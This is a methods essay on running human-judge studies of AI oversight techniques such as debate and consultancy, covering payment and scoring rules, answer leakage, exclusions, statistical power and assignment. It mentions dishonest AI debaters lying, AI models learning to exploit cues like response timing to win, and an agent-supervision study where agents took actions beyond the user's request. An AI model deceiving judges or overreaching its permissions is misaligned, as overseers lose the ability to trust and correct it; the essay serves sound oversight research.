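The last row assumes a payment of $0.25 × (1 − (1 − p)²) per question and judges who always report 75% or always report 85%. A judge who could tell easy questions from hard ones would earn somewhat more. Even so, the only payment in the table that rewards honest probabilities gives judges a weak incentive to check.

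A threshold bonus motivates judges most when the threshold is just above the score they could get by copying. Recchia and colleagues cite a review from 2000 in which such schemes improved performance on various laboratory tasks. But judges who can't reach the threshold have no reason to try. If the bonus requires 17 correct answers, a judge who could improve from 55% to 65% accuracy by working harder would gain only 20 cents. If the bonus depends only on the number of correct answers, judges also have no reason to report whether they are 51% or 99% confident.

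Paying a bonus only above an accuracy threshold can also bias a comparison between methods. If the threshold is just above what judges usually score with debate but far above what they score alone, the debate group has more reason to try. Paying per correct answer avoids this problem, although it rewards effort less for the same total cost. It is probably the better default, provided the payment is large enough to make checking worthwhile. Any payment for accuracy also gives participants a reason to consult other AI tools.

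### Do people understand scoring rules?

A proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best choice for a person who understands the payments and wants the highest expected amount. Someone who dislikes risk may choose a safer report. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, proposed having the report determine a person's chance of winning a fixed prize. Anyone who prefers a higher chance of winning should then tell the truth, whatever their attitude to risk.

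In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether people report their beliefs honestly in practice. A computer chose a red or a blue urn, and students had to state the probability that it was red. They already knew this probability, so they only had to repeat it to report honestly. A student who reported q had a 1 − (1 − q)² chance of winning $8 if the urn was red and a 1 − q² chance if it was blue.

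In the group that saw the chances of winning for each possible report, 41.5% of reports were false, compared with 21.7% in a second group of students who were told only that accurate reporting gave the best chance of winning. When the true probability was not 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%. The first group's false reports also tended to move towards 50%. A third group had a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning, and 32.5% of its reports were false, still well above the second group's rate.

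Under this rule, a small change in the report barely lowers the chance of winning. A student who knew that the probability was 80% had an 84% chance of winning if they reported 80% and an 83% chance if they reported 70%, a difference worth eight cents. But reporting 70% raised the chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the less likely urn came up. Some students explained that they had stayed at 50% because this guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize with either urn.

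The distortion was large enough to change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that had found men more overconfident than women about their performance. They found the same difference when participants did not see the details of the scoring rule, and no difference when they did. A debate study that measures average confidence could miss a real effect in the same way.

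The New York interface showed judges the score they would get if each answer were correct, which resembles the display that increased false reports. But it used a different scoring rule, and no money was at stake. Below 90% confidence, judges were underconfident in human debates, as would be expected if the display pushed their reports towards 50%, but overconfident in human consultancies. The display's effect on the New York results is therefore unclear.

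Recent online studies also favour simpler methods. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found that the binarized rule took more time and effort than asking people for their beliefs without rewarding accuracy, and produced larger errors. Burdea and Woon, in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, also found that respondents took the least time when paid a flat fee. However, Danz and colleagues cite older studies in which payment improved reports.

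These experiments mostly concern how people report a belief. Judges of a debate must first form one, which takes effort they may need to be paid for. It would be reasonable to pay judges for correct answers and ask for the probability separately, in plain language. If a scoring rule determines part of the payment, researchers can truthfully tell judges that honest reports earn the most, and offer the formula on request. Danz and colleagues did this with one group, and one student out of 60 asked for the formula.

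Judges should also choose an answer separately from stating a probability, because otherwise the score for a cautious judge who reports 50% depends on the scoring rule. In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the participant gave it more than 50%, so a report of exactly 50% was marked wrong. In their second, the same report earned half a point.

### Time floors, fatigue and dropout

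Most online studies exclude some participants for carelessness. Before their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues registered criteria that excluded anyone who averaged less than two minutes a question or gave more than three wrong answers to comprehension questions about the instructions. They recruited replacements until they had the planned number of people. Registering the criteria in advance prevented them from choosing exclusions that improved the result, but a minimum time could still exclude more people under one method than another.

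Suppose two methods work equally well. Each group has 80 careful judges who are 80% accurate and 20 careless ones who guess and are right half the time. In one group, the materials are short, so a minimum time requirement excludes 16 of the careless judges. In the other, even clicking through the longer debate takes a while, so the same requirement excludes only four. The remaining judges score 78.6% in the first group and 75% in the second, a difference of 3.6 points created by the exclusion rule. If the researcher replaces everyone who was excluded, the groups will be equal in size again and the problem will be harder to see.

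The same objection applies to excluding people who ask too few questions, send very short messages or fail a check on the content of the debate, because the method can affect all of these. Comprehension checks are safest when everyone takes the same one before being assigned to a method. Later signs of carelessness can help describe the groups, but the main analysis should keep every judge assigned to a method. A second analysis can apply the exclusions to show how much they change the results.

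A minimum time built into the interface avoids excluding anyone, but people can wait without reading. Recchia and colleagues got better evidence of effort in their second experiment by having participants record their screens during the 20 minutes of research. In the first wave, people who finished early had to spend the remaining time checking the AI's claims. The second wave dropped this rule and let people take longer than 20 minutes, though few did.

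Fatigue is harder to assess, and oversight studies rarely measure it. The second experiment took about 16 hours per person over several weeks. The researchers randomised the order of questions, which spreads fatigue evenly across them but doesn't remove it. A method with more reading will probably still tire judges sooner. The accuracy of Bowman and colleagues' assisted participants stayed nearly constant, but they may still have tired, since learning could have offset the effect. Researchers can set session length by piloting the most demanding method and checking when accuracy or time per question starts to fall.

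Judges who drop out can bias the result as much as judges whom the researcher removes. Suppose 100 judges start in each group. Everyone in the consultancy group finishes and scores 74%, while 15 people abandon the longer debates and the other 85 score 80%. If those 15 would have scored 50%, the full debate group would have scored 75.5%, and its lead would shrink from 6 points to 1.5. In Recchia and colleagues' study, 67 of a planned 70 people completed the first wave, although at least one participant handed the work to somebody else. Researchers should report how many people left each group and at what point, and pay people for the part they completed so that their answers remain usable.

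## How can the answer reach the judge by an unintended route?

Leakage occurs when the correct answer reaches the judge by any route other than the oversight method being tested. Judges who try hard will use any clue they can find, including unintended ones. For example, if honest debaters always reply faster, a judge can do well by timing them. Leakage usually makes a method look better than it is, but it can also hide a real advantage if it affects only the comparison condition.

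Suppose judges in consultancy work out the answer in 48% of sessions and guess in the rest, with a 50% chance of being right. Their accuracy is then 74%. If a stray clue raises their chance of guessing right to 60%, their accuracy rises to about 79%. If accuracy in debate stayed at 84%, debate's lead would shrink from ten points to five.

### Leakage or legitimate evidence?

Catching a debater in a lie is legitimate evidence, because debate is supposed to expose lies. The original proposal told judges to vote against any debater caught lying. Michael and colleagues relaxed this rule because human debaters also make honest mistakes, and asked judges to decide which answer the question writer had marked as correct. Judges still usually turned against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie. But this evidence can mislead them. In 8% of the wrong verdicts in human debates, or about two cases,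 the opponent had exposed a false statement by the debater arguing for the correct answer. In at least one debate, the debater arguing for the correct answer lied on purpose.

A clue is probably leakage if real supervisors wouldn't have it, or if it would stop indicating the truth once developers trained the AI to win. Response time is leakage by the second criterion, because an AI can learn to wait before it replies. A caught lie is legitimate evidence if debate works as intended, since lies should then be hard to defend against an informed opponent. The judges in that study could legitimately use GPT-4's clumsy lying in 2023 as evidence, but a better liar wouldn't give them the same clues.

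A single verdict can combine both kinds of clue. In one debate that Michael and colleagues published, the question was why a Russian spy had sold weapons to some Cubans. The judge correctly decided, with 99% confidence, that the spy wanted scapegoats. One reason was that the other debater had not contested the evidence for this, which is how debate should work. But the judge also guessed that the scapegoating was the story's final twist, and noticed that the supporting quotations came from later in the text. Someone who knows how spy stories tend to end could have guessed the twist without any debate.

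### Clues in the interface

Dishonest debaters in the New York University study often took longer to write their speeches. Michael and colleagues therefore hid both speeches from the judge until both debaters had submitted them, so the judge couldn't tell which debater had caused a long wait. This precaution can't work in consultancy, which has only one expert. There, a researcher can make the judge wait a fixed time for every reply, set longer than almost any expert needs to write one. AI experts' replies need the same fixed wait if a pilot shows that they take longer to argue for false answers than for true ones.

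Speaking order can also influence the judge. The New York debaters wrote their opening statements simultaneously, partly so that the first speaker could not frame the whole debate and a dishonest second speaker could not build a story around the honest debater's argument. Later speeches were sequential, which made the debates easier to follow, but debater A always spoke first. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues made every round simultaneous because earlier work had found that judges can favour the second speaker. They also produced two versions of each debate, with the arguments swapped, which gave 200 debates on 100 pairs of statements.

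Randomly assigning the speaking order prevents it from revealing the answer, but doesn't stop judges from favouring one position. If judges are right 90% of the time when the honest debater speaks last and 70% when the honest debater speaks first, their measured accuracy will be 80% in a balanced study and 90% in one where the honest debater always speaks last. Researchers should report accuracy for both orders, since a 20-point difference between them would be an important weakness in the method even if the orders were balanced.

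Even with a length limit, the judge may be able to guess the correct answer from which argument is longer. In the New York study, the two human debaters together used an average of 1,319 of their 1,500 characters per round, so one side could still write noticeably more than the other. Carro and colleagues set a limit of 100 words per turn, mainly to keep readers' attention. Researchers should use a pilot to count how often the longer argument supports the correct answer. If that happens in well over half of debates, they can set a minimum length as well as a maximum.

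Judges respond to style. Michael and colleagues found that in 13% of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the judge had relied on superficial behaviour. They classified only the mistakes, so nobody knows how often relying on such behaviour led to a correct verdict. In feedback sessions, they advised participants to hide their frustration and warned judges not to trust an expert just for engaging with them. They also hid participants' identities until everyone had completed a feedback form. In a pool of 19 people, a judge who recognised a debater's writing might have known how that person usually argued when lying. On the form, they asked participants to guess who else had taken part, so researchers can check whether judges did better when they guessed correctly.

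Studies usually balance the position of the correct answer less carefully than they should. Suppose the correct option is A on 24 of 48 questions, and an AI gets 12 of the 48 wrong. If A is correct on nine of those 12, a judge who always picks A will appear to catch 75% of the AI's errors without reading anything. Recchia and colleagues avoided this in their second experiment by making A correct on exactly half of the questions GPT-4 got right and exactly half of those it got wrong. A judge who always picks A would then catch only half of the errors, as expected from guessing.

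### Clues from repetition

A judge who has seen one debate about a story brings some knowledge of its plot to the next debate about it. Debaters in the New York study's human debates quoted only 3.5% of the story on average, but they also summarised the plot and argued about the characters' motives. The wording of a question can reveal facts too, since a judge who reads a question about why a spy sold weapons learns that he sold them. Michael and colleagues ran almost three human debates per story on average, so they let each participant judge only one question about each story. They also kept anyone who had read a story from judging debates about it, and discussed a story in feedback sessions only after everyone had finished with it.

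These rules work only if participants don't talk to each other. Students who meet regularly may mention a memorable debate to someone who hasn't yet judged it. A researcher can check for this by comparing the first and last judgments on each story. If later judges are more accurate despite having no more practice, information is probably spreading.

Feedback after each session helps judges improve, but it also teaches them how the question writers think, which is a less obvious way the answer can leak. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that judges were in effect predicting what the writer had in mind, including the writer's possible mistakes, and they told participants how the questions had been produced. Judges who also argue as debaters get extra practice at this prediction, because they see many pairs of correct and tempting wrong answers. Researchers who take part as judges have a similar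 advantage if they have worked with the question set.

What judges learn about the answer key from feedback would be useless to a supervisor who asks an AI a question that has no answer key. To measure how much judges are learning about the key, researchers can ask them to answer new questions without a debate, once at the start of the study and again at the end. Improvement on these questions can't come from the oversight method. Researchers can also withhold feedback from a random subset of judges, though this group may do worse for the legitimate reason that it never learned to judge debates properly.

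Feedback can also help participants exploit a fixed number of wrong answers. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the AI's recorded answer was wrong on exactly one of each participant's four questions. With feedback, a participant who knew this and had already seen the AI's one mistake could have accepted the rest of its answers. The researchers told participants only that the AI was right most of the time, did not say how many questions to expect, and varied the position of the wrong answer.

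Using each judge only once, as Carro and colleagues did, prevents most of these leaks, but it leaves every judge a beginner.

### Help from outside

Many study questions come from published exams and textbooks, so participants may find the answer by pasting the question into a search engine. Recchia and colleagues took their law questions from an American bar exam practice book and their surgery questions from a textbook. In the first experiment, they told participants not to use Google or any other outside service. The second experiment allowed web research, so they reworded the questions and added irrelevant details, had experts confirm that each question still had a clear answer, and checked that Google did not return the original. An expert wrote the Lojban questions from scratch.

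Judges may also be able to find the hidden text online. Because the New York stories are in the public domain, a judge who searched for one of the debaters' exact quotations could probably have found the whole story. Nothing suggests that anyone in that small group did this, but strangers working at home would have less reason not to. Studies could prevent this by using newly written stories or unpublished documents.

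A chatbot can answer a reworded question as easily as the original, so rewording doesn't stop participants from using one. Recchia and colleagues banned AI tools in their second experiment and named ChatGPT, Bard and Bing Chat as examples. Such a ban is now harder to follow, because search engines often show an AI-written answer above the results, and a participant doing honest research may read it without meaning to.

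Suppose judges are right 55% of the time without help and 75% with the method under test, and a chatbot is right 95% of the time. If 20% of the judges in each group secretly copy the chatbot, the groups score 63% and 79%, and the gain falls from 20 points to 16. If only the unaided group does this, perhaps because they have no other help, the gain falls to 12 points.

Cheating can also look like successful oversight. A study that uses recorded answers from an older model may ask judges to find mistakes that newer chatbots no longer make. If honest judges catch 40% of these mistakes, and 20% of participants consult a chatbot that gets 90% of the same questions right, the group will appear to catch 50%. The researcher may then attribute this result to the judges' skill at questioning the older model. Before the study, researchers should put every question to the chatbots that participants are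 likely to use.

Bans on chatbots are difficult to enforce. Screen recordings don't show whether a participant used a chatbot on their phone, and they take a long time to review. The recordings from Recchia and colleagues' second experiment would have come to almost 1,700 hours. The researchers tried to convert them into text automatically, to train a model on good research habits. Their first system identified web addresses correctly 61%, 77% and 14% of the time in three test videos, which would be too unreliable for detecting visits to chatbots. A second system, which used a language model to read the screen, seemed much better, but the researchers had no suitable data for measuring its accuracy.

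Another approach is to include a task that people can do and AI can't. After the main questions in the first experiment, participants had to solve a puzzle about pushing blocks around a grid, which the researchers had designed to be too hard for GPT-4. Such puzzles go out of date as models improve, so researchers have to retest them before each study. A participant who solves the puzzle unaided may also have used a chatbot for everything else.

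Two other checks would give better evidence about the judgments themselves. The researcher can include a few questions that popular chatbots consistently get wrong but that people can answer from the material provided. Participants who repeatedly give the chatbots' answers have probably used one. The researcher can also have a random subset of participants work under supervision in a room without phones. If this group is much less accurate than people working at home, outside help is a likely explanation, although being watched may also affect how people work.

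### A model that changes its answer

To measure how well judges catch a model's errors, researchers have to know when the model is wrong. Before their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues recorded GPT-3.5's answers by asking it to reply to each question with a single letter. Participants then talked to the live model, which could explain its reasoning and might reach a different answer. Participants were right on 72 of the 192 questions that GPT-3.5 had earlier got wrong. The researchers read these conversations and the participants' notes to find out why.

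| What happened in the conversation | Cases |
|---|---|
| Participant exposed a contradiction or pieced the answer together | 40 |
| Live model supported the correct answer and did not clearly contradict itself | 20 |
| Participant learned nothing useful | 6 |
| Participant seems to have entered the opposite of the intended answer | 4 |
| Participant asked an outside source | 1 |
| Participant already knew the answer | 1 |

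The apparent success rate was 37.5% (72 of 192), but questioning the model therefore seems to have helped in only 40 cases, or 21% of the total. In the 20 cases where the live model supported the correct answer, participants would have been recorded as catching an error just by believing it. Only one case of outside help was identified, but there may have been more, since participants had little reason to mention it in their notes.

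The live model may also have made the opposite change, arguing for the wrong answer on some of the questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly in advance but participants got wrong. The researchers did not classify these cases, so the net effect on overall accuracy is unknown.

Researchers could instead classify each question by what the model said during the conversation. But the participant's questions influence what the model says, so a skilled participant who led it to the correct answer would lose credit for catching the error. Asking the model several times in advance helps only partly. If it answers a question correctly 40% of the time, the majority of five attempts will be wrong about 68% of the time, but the model will still give the correct answer in about 40% of conversations.

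Frozen transcripts solve the problem, because every judge sees the same recorded text and the researcher knows which answer it supports. Recchia and colleagues switched to fixed written answers for their second experiment. Freezing also lets researchers remove faulty material before any judge sees it. Carro and colleagues were concerned that models trained to be truthful might drift towards the same position while appearing to disagree, so they required each debater to stay consistent with a broad claim about the topic as well as the specific answer. This kept the two sides apart, but it could also make the false side easier to reject, because it had to defend a larger falsehood. Researchers who discard transcripts in which the false side gives up should report how many they discarded, since the remaining questions will be the ones where lying is easier.

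Judges can't ask questions when the transcript is frozen. When Michael and colleagues tried debates without judge participation in their pilot, judges were left with basic confusions. Debaters also repeated the same arguments, and debates often ended too early because the honest side overestimated how convincing it had been. Studies that use frozen transcripts also can't test how well judges cross-examine a model, which was the main strategy in the study by Bowman and colleagues. The lack of interaction may matter less for consultancy, since Recchia and colleagues note that Khan and colleagues found little difference between interactive and fixed consultancy.

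A frozen version is better for studying whether judges can evaluate arguments, but studying whether they can question a model effectively requires a live one. In that case, the researcher should choose questions on which the model gives the same answer in nearly every test conversation, including conversations that ask for its reasoning. The researcher will then learn little about unstable errors, which are probably the easiest to expose by asking the same question twice.

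### Checks for the pilot

Each of these checks removes the oversight method and tests whether the answer can still get through.

| Check | What the judge or researcher uses | What a positive result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | The question and its options | Prior knowledge, or clues in the wording |
| Surface features only | Speaking order, length, response time and number of quotations, with the words blanked out | Clues in the interface or in how experts write |
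| Outside help | A search engine and current chatbots | Participants could look up the answer |
| Repeated questioning | The live model, asked each question about 20 times | The recorded answers are unreliable |

The judges' starting probabilities in the New York study were an informal question-only check. They lay between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, which is good evidence that judges did not think they knew the answers but weaker evidence that the questions contained no clues, because a judge who reports 50% may still pick the right answer more than half the time if forced to choose. A proper check requires participants to choose an answer and rewards them for choosing correctly. If each pilot collects 200 independent choices between two options, guessing will produce a score between about 43% and 57% in 95% of pilots.

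The problem was small in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment. Participants' initial accuracy was 55%, slightly but significantly above chance, and 60% when they said they were doing more than guessing. Some of them probably knew a little law or medicine, but the options may also have contained clues. For example, each wrong Lojban option was a scrambled copy of the correct sentence, and someone who knows no Lojban might still notice that one version looks odd.

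The surface-feature check can use people or a simple statistical model. The researcher fits the model to half of the questions and tests whether it can predict the correct side on the other half. One rule worth testing this way, from the feedback sessions in the New York study, is to be suspicious of AI arguments with very few quotations. If counting quotations alone identifies the correct answer 65% of the time, judges may not need to read the arguments closely. This is not necessarily leakage, because the correct answer may have more support in the text. Response time, however, does not reflect support in the text, so the interface should hide it.

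When a check finds a problem, the researcher should fix the general cause before removing individual questions. If 20 people guess on each of 100 two-choice questions, about two questions will have at least 15 correct guesses by luck. So it is safer to rewrite the questions that contain an identifiable clue and then repeat the check with new judges.

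## How many judges and questions are needed, and how should they be assigned?

A study can avoid all the problems described so far and still collect too little data to tell two methods apart. A large number of judgments can make a study seem to have more data than it does. Someone who is easily fooled will probably be fooled more than once, so another judgment from the same person adds less information than one from someone new. The New York University study, for example, collected 413 judgments from 19 people, or almost 22 each.

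### Repeated judgments by the same person

Statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of judgments per person and ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same person. If ρ is 0, knowing whether a person's first judgment was right doesn't help predict whether their next one will be. If ρ is 1, each person is always right or always wrong, so further judgments from the same person add no information. The effective sample size is the total number of judgments divided by the design effect, and it is the number of independent judgments that would give as much information.

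Even a small correlation matters when each person makes many judgments. If ρ is 0.05 with 22 judgments per person, the design effect is about 2, so the 413 judgments carry about as much information as 200 independent ones.

This formula applies when different people judge under each method. If the same people judge under both, a good judge raises both scores, and much of the variation between judges cancels out of the comparison. When every judge gives m judgments under each method, the design effect for the difference becomes

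1 + (m − 1)ρ − mρ′,

where ρ′ is the correlation between a person's judgments under one method and their judgments under the other. With m = 8 and ρ = 0.05, separate groups of judges have a design effect of 1.35. Using the same judges lowers it to 0.95 if skill carries over completely (ρ′ = 0.05), but leaves it at 1.35 if skill with one method has nothing to do with skill with the other (ρ′ = 0).

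People can also influence each other. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, some participants discussed a debate in small online groups before giving a final answer. The researchers therefore treated each chat room as one unit when they tested whether discussion changed accuracy.

### How strong was the 2023 result?

The main comparison by Michael and colleagues was between 154 human debates, in which judges reached 130 correct verdicts (84%), and 96 human consultancies, in which they reached 71 (74%; p = 0.04). If one more debate had ended in a wrong verdict, the same test would have given p = 0.06. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about zero to 21 percentage points.

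The study was small for a difference of this size. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, a researcher needs roughly

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent judgments per condition, where p₁ and p₂ are the true accuracies. The 7.85 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 80% target. For 84% and 74%, the formula gives 257, and a slightly more exact version gives 260. With 154 debates and 96 consultancies, the chance of a significant result was only about 49%, even if every judgment was independent.

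In a study of this size, an observed difference would be statistically significant only if it was about ten points or more. If debate's true advantage was six points, the study would either have found no significant difference or have overestimated the advantage by about two-thirds or more.

Allowing for repeated judgments weakens the result a little further. Each participant judged about eight human debates and five human consultancies on average. With ρ = 0.05, the effective sample sizes would be 114 and 80, and the p-value would rise to about 0.07. This adjustment may be too large because some participants judged under both methods, or too small because some judged far more often than others, with two of them together judging 36 of the 154 debates.

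Michael and colleagues acknowledged that their judgments were not independent and ran two checks. The first, mentioned earlier, adjusted for who judged each session and left debate's advantage barely significant. It used a mixed model, which estimates differences between judges and between methods together. The model's estimates imply that ρ was about 0.02 for human debates and 0.09 for human consultancies, so 0.05 is a reasonable value for illustration. But the model had no term for stories or questions.

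The second check was meant to cover those. If some stories made every debate easy and others made every debate hard, verdicts about the same story would vary less than verdicts overall. The researchers found no clear sign of this. The variance was 0.13 across all human debates and averaged 0.15 within stories. The check could not have detected a small correlation, because ρ = 0.05 within stories would lower the expected variance only from 0.13 to about 0.12. But a correlation that small would have mattered little, because with about three debates per story the design effect would have been only 1.1.

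The four conditions in the study also allow six pairwise comparisons, and a strict correction for six tests would require a p-value below 0.008. Julian Michael has said that the team made no such correction. He explained that the comparison between the human conditions was their main one, because they expected debate and consultancy to differ more as the experts became more skilled. This defence is reasonable, and strongest when researchers publish their main comparison before collecting data. Michael also wished they had more data, but estimated that each human debate took about two person-hours. At that rate, 260 debates would take more than 500 person-hours.

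The result is moderate evidence that debate helped these judges more than consultancy did. It says much less about how large the advantage was.

### Choosing the number of judges

A researcher can recruit more judges or ask each one for more judgments. The table shows how many of each are needed to match 260 independent judgments per condition, assuming separate judges for each method and ρ = 0.05.

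| Judgments per person | Design effect | Judgments per condition | Judges per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 260 | 260 |
| 4 | 1.15 | 299 | 75 |
| 8 | 1.35 | 351 | 44 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 507 | 26 |
| 48 | 3.35 | 871 | 19 |

If training is expensive, 26 judges making 20 judgments each may cost less than 75 judges making four each. But fewer than 13 judges per condition cannot be enough, because one judge can contribute no more information than 1/ρ = 20 independent judgments, however many judgments they make.

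The size of the expected difference matters even more. To detect a difference between 84% and 79%, a study needs about 940 independent judgments per condition. Researchers should therefore plan the study around the smallest difference that would change their decision about a method, not around an earlier study's effect size, which may have been overestimated.

### Questions are a sample too

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised language researchers for testing whether their results would hold for new people but not whether they would hold for new words. An experiment might seem to show that people read nouns faster than verbs, when it had only shown that they read its 20 nouns faster than its 20 verbs. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Treating Stimuli as a Random Factor in Social Psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) showed that the same mistake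 could produce many false positives in social psychology, and recommended mixed models that treat both the participants and the materials as samples.

Oversight researchers face the same problem, because a developer wants to know whether a method will work on questions that were not in the study. If every question appears under both methods, differences in difficulty mostly cancel out, but differences in how much the method helps remain. Suppose the improvement in accuracy from debate varies across questions with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 12 questions, the choice of questions alone gives the average improvement a margin of error of about 11 points, however many judges take part. The margin falls to about six points with 48 questions and about three with 200.

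In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 people answered the same 48 questions. The researchers modelled the log odds that participants gave to the correct answer, which varied much more between questions (standard deviation 0.85) than between people (0.29). If the results are used to predict the average for new people on new questions, the sample of 48 questions adds a standard error of 0.12 and the sample of 106 people adds only 0.03, so another thousand participants would hardly have improved the prediction.

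### Many people or many questions each?

The two experiments by Recchia and colleagues divided their effort very differently.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 192 | 106 |
| Questions per person | 4 | 48 |
| Questions in the pool | 192 | 48 |
| Total judgments | 768 | 5,088 |
| Effective sample size if ρ = 0.05 | 668 | 1,519 |
| Power target | 85% for a small effect | 90% for a gain of about 8 points |
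| Comparison the target applied to | Assisted people against the model alone | People with and without research guidance |

The first plan covered more questions and lost little precision to repetition. But its power target applied to comparing all 192 people with a fixed score of 75%. The comparison between people who read two opposing arguments and people who did not had only about 96 people in each group, and its power to detect an effect of the same standardised size was about 28%. People who read both arguments scored 73% and the others scored 69%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +10 points, so the experiment could not rule out a substantial benefit from reading both arguments.

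The null result of the second experiment is much more informative. Participants' scores varied less than the researchers seem to have expected when they simulated the study, so the interval for the effect of guidance was narrow, from about −3 to +1 points. For these questions, that rules out the eight-point gain they were looking for. A different set could still show such a gain, particularly since only 12 of the 48 questions included a model error for participants to catch.

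#### When the planned analysis fails

Recchia and colleagues planned to use mixed models for most of their main tests in the first experiment, to allow for differences between people and between questions. Some of these models failed to converge, meaning the software could not settle on a set of estimates. Others produced a singular fit, which usually means the data contained too little information to estimate one of the sources of variation. This is common when a model is complicated and each person answers only four questions. The researchers also reported simpler models that left out these differences and so treated repeated answers as independent.

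Researchers can check before the study whether a model is too complicated by simulating data with the planned number of people and questions and trying to fit the model to it. They should also state in advance which simpler analysis they will use if the model can't be fitted. One option is to calculate a single score per person and compare the averages, as Recchia and colleagues did for the main tests in their second experiment. This handles repeated judgments correctly but ignores the sampling of questions.

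A statistical model can run without errors and still omit an important source of variation. In the second experiment, the researchers measured how much participants' log odds for the correct answer rose between their first and final judgments. The rise was smaller with guidance, by 0.17 in the comparison of individual scores (p = 0.09) and by 0.16 in the mixed model (p = 0.010). The estimates are almost the same, but the standard error was about 0.09 in the first analysis and 0.06 in the second.

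The mixed model accounted for differences in people's overall performance but not for differences in how much they improved, so it probably treated each person's 48 changes as more independent than they were. A correlation of only 0.03 between those changes would explain the gap between the standard errors. The usual solution is to add a term for individual differences in improvement.

#### Two waves

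In the first wave of the second experiment, people with guidance scored about two points lower than people without it (p = 0.027). In the second wave, after the researchers changed the instructions and pay, people with guidance scored about one point higher (p = 0.54). The effect of guidance differed between the waves by three or four points, with a margin of error of slightly more than four, so chance could explain the change, rather than the new instructions and pay.

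If Recchia and colleagues had stopped after the first wave, they might have reported that guidance made people perform worse. But they had registered both waves and the combined analysis in advance, and the combined difference was not significant (p = 0.19). Checking the results twice and stopping at the first significant one raises the risk of a false positive from 5% to about 8%.

### A gain for one method and none for the other

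Carro and colleagues found a significant gain under debate (41.3% to 57.6%) but no significant change under consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%). Each test compares a group with its own starting point, not with the other group, so these results don't establish that debate works better than consultancy. Two results that differ only slightly can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

The paper specifies two tests that directly compare methods, one on final accuracy and one on how much each person improved. The published counts allow approximate versions of both, and of a third analysis that adjusts final accuracy for each person's first answer. The p-values below are not corrected for multiple tests.

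| What the analysis compares | Debate's advantage | 95% interval | Approximate p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 9 points | −6 to 24 | 0.25 |
| Final accuracy, adjusted for first answers | 12 points | −2 to 27 | 0.09 |
| Improvement from first to final answer | 19 points | 2 to 36 | 0.03 |

The estimates differ because the debate group started ten points lower. If people's first answers were mostly guesses, that group may have guessed badly. A second round of guessing would bring both groups to about the same level, so the debate group would appear to gain ten points on the consultancy group even if neither method had any effect. This regression to the mean would make the 19-point estimate too high.

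But if the first answers reflected firm beliefs, the consultancy group really did start out more accurate, and comparing only final accuracy would understate debate's benefit. The adjusted analysis estimates from the data how well first answers predict final ones, so its result lies between the other two results. It is usually the best choice when researchers assign people at random.

The groups' makeup explains between two and four points of the ten-point gap in starting accuracy. In the consultancy group, 48 of the 80 people held the correct general belief about their topic, compared with 47 of the 92 in the debate group. Most of the remaining gap comes from people with mistaken general beliefs, who gave the right first answer 20% of the time in the debate group and 37.5% of the time in the consultancy group.

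The data favour debate over consultancy but don't establish that it worked better. Only one of the three analyses has a p-value below 0.05, and that analysis is the most vulnerable to regression to the mean. Its p-value would probably rise above 0.05 after a correction for multiple tests. The researchers' own correction appears to have raised the p-value for the gain under debate from about 0.003 to 0.028.

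A larger study could have given a clearer answer. Carro and colleagues had calculated that 200 participants would be enough to detect a medium-sized interaction between the method and people's prior beliefs, which suited one of their research questions. But a direct comparison of final accuracy between groups of 92 and 80 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 21 percentage points or more.

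### Assigning judges to methods

Random assignment prevents researchers and participants from choosing who uses which method. It works best when all the methods run during the same period, so that any changes in judges, instructions or software affect them all about equally.

Recchia and colleagues changed the pay and instructions between waves of their second experiment, which could easily have ruined the comparison between people with and without guidance. But they assigned people at random within each wave, so the change affected both groups alike.

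Michael and colleagues added consultancy four months after they began collecting debates, so their adjustment for who judged each session can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the date. Dropping the debates collected before consultancy began would partly fix this, because the remaining sessions would come from the same months, but it would leave fewer debates in a study that already had too few.

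Carro and colleagues also changed participants' pay during their project. It averaged £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate. The difference may not have affected accuracy, but an effect of pay would have been easier to rule out if they had paid the same rate for both methods over the same period.

The same precaution applies to research on how people supervise AI agents. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected each action, a second relied on a model to review them, and a third set rules in advance for categories such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule allowed the action, required the agent to ask first,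 or forbade it.

People who set rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions than people who reviewed each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points fewer than the automated reviewer (3.2 to 25.8). The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most of the unwanted actions when the agent asked.

Suppose a researcher running a study of this kind recruited extra people for only one of the three groups, and these late recruits were less careful, so they scored ten points lower at blocking unwanted actions under any permission system. If they made up half of their group, that group's score would fall by five points for a reason unrelated to its permission system. Recruiting a few more people for all three groups at the same time would keep the comparison fair and show whether late recruits behave differently.

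Yan's experiment is limited by the number of unwanted actions it used as well as by the number of people. Everyone saw the same seven actions, so the results may not hold for other actions, however many people take part.

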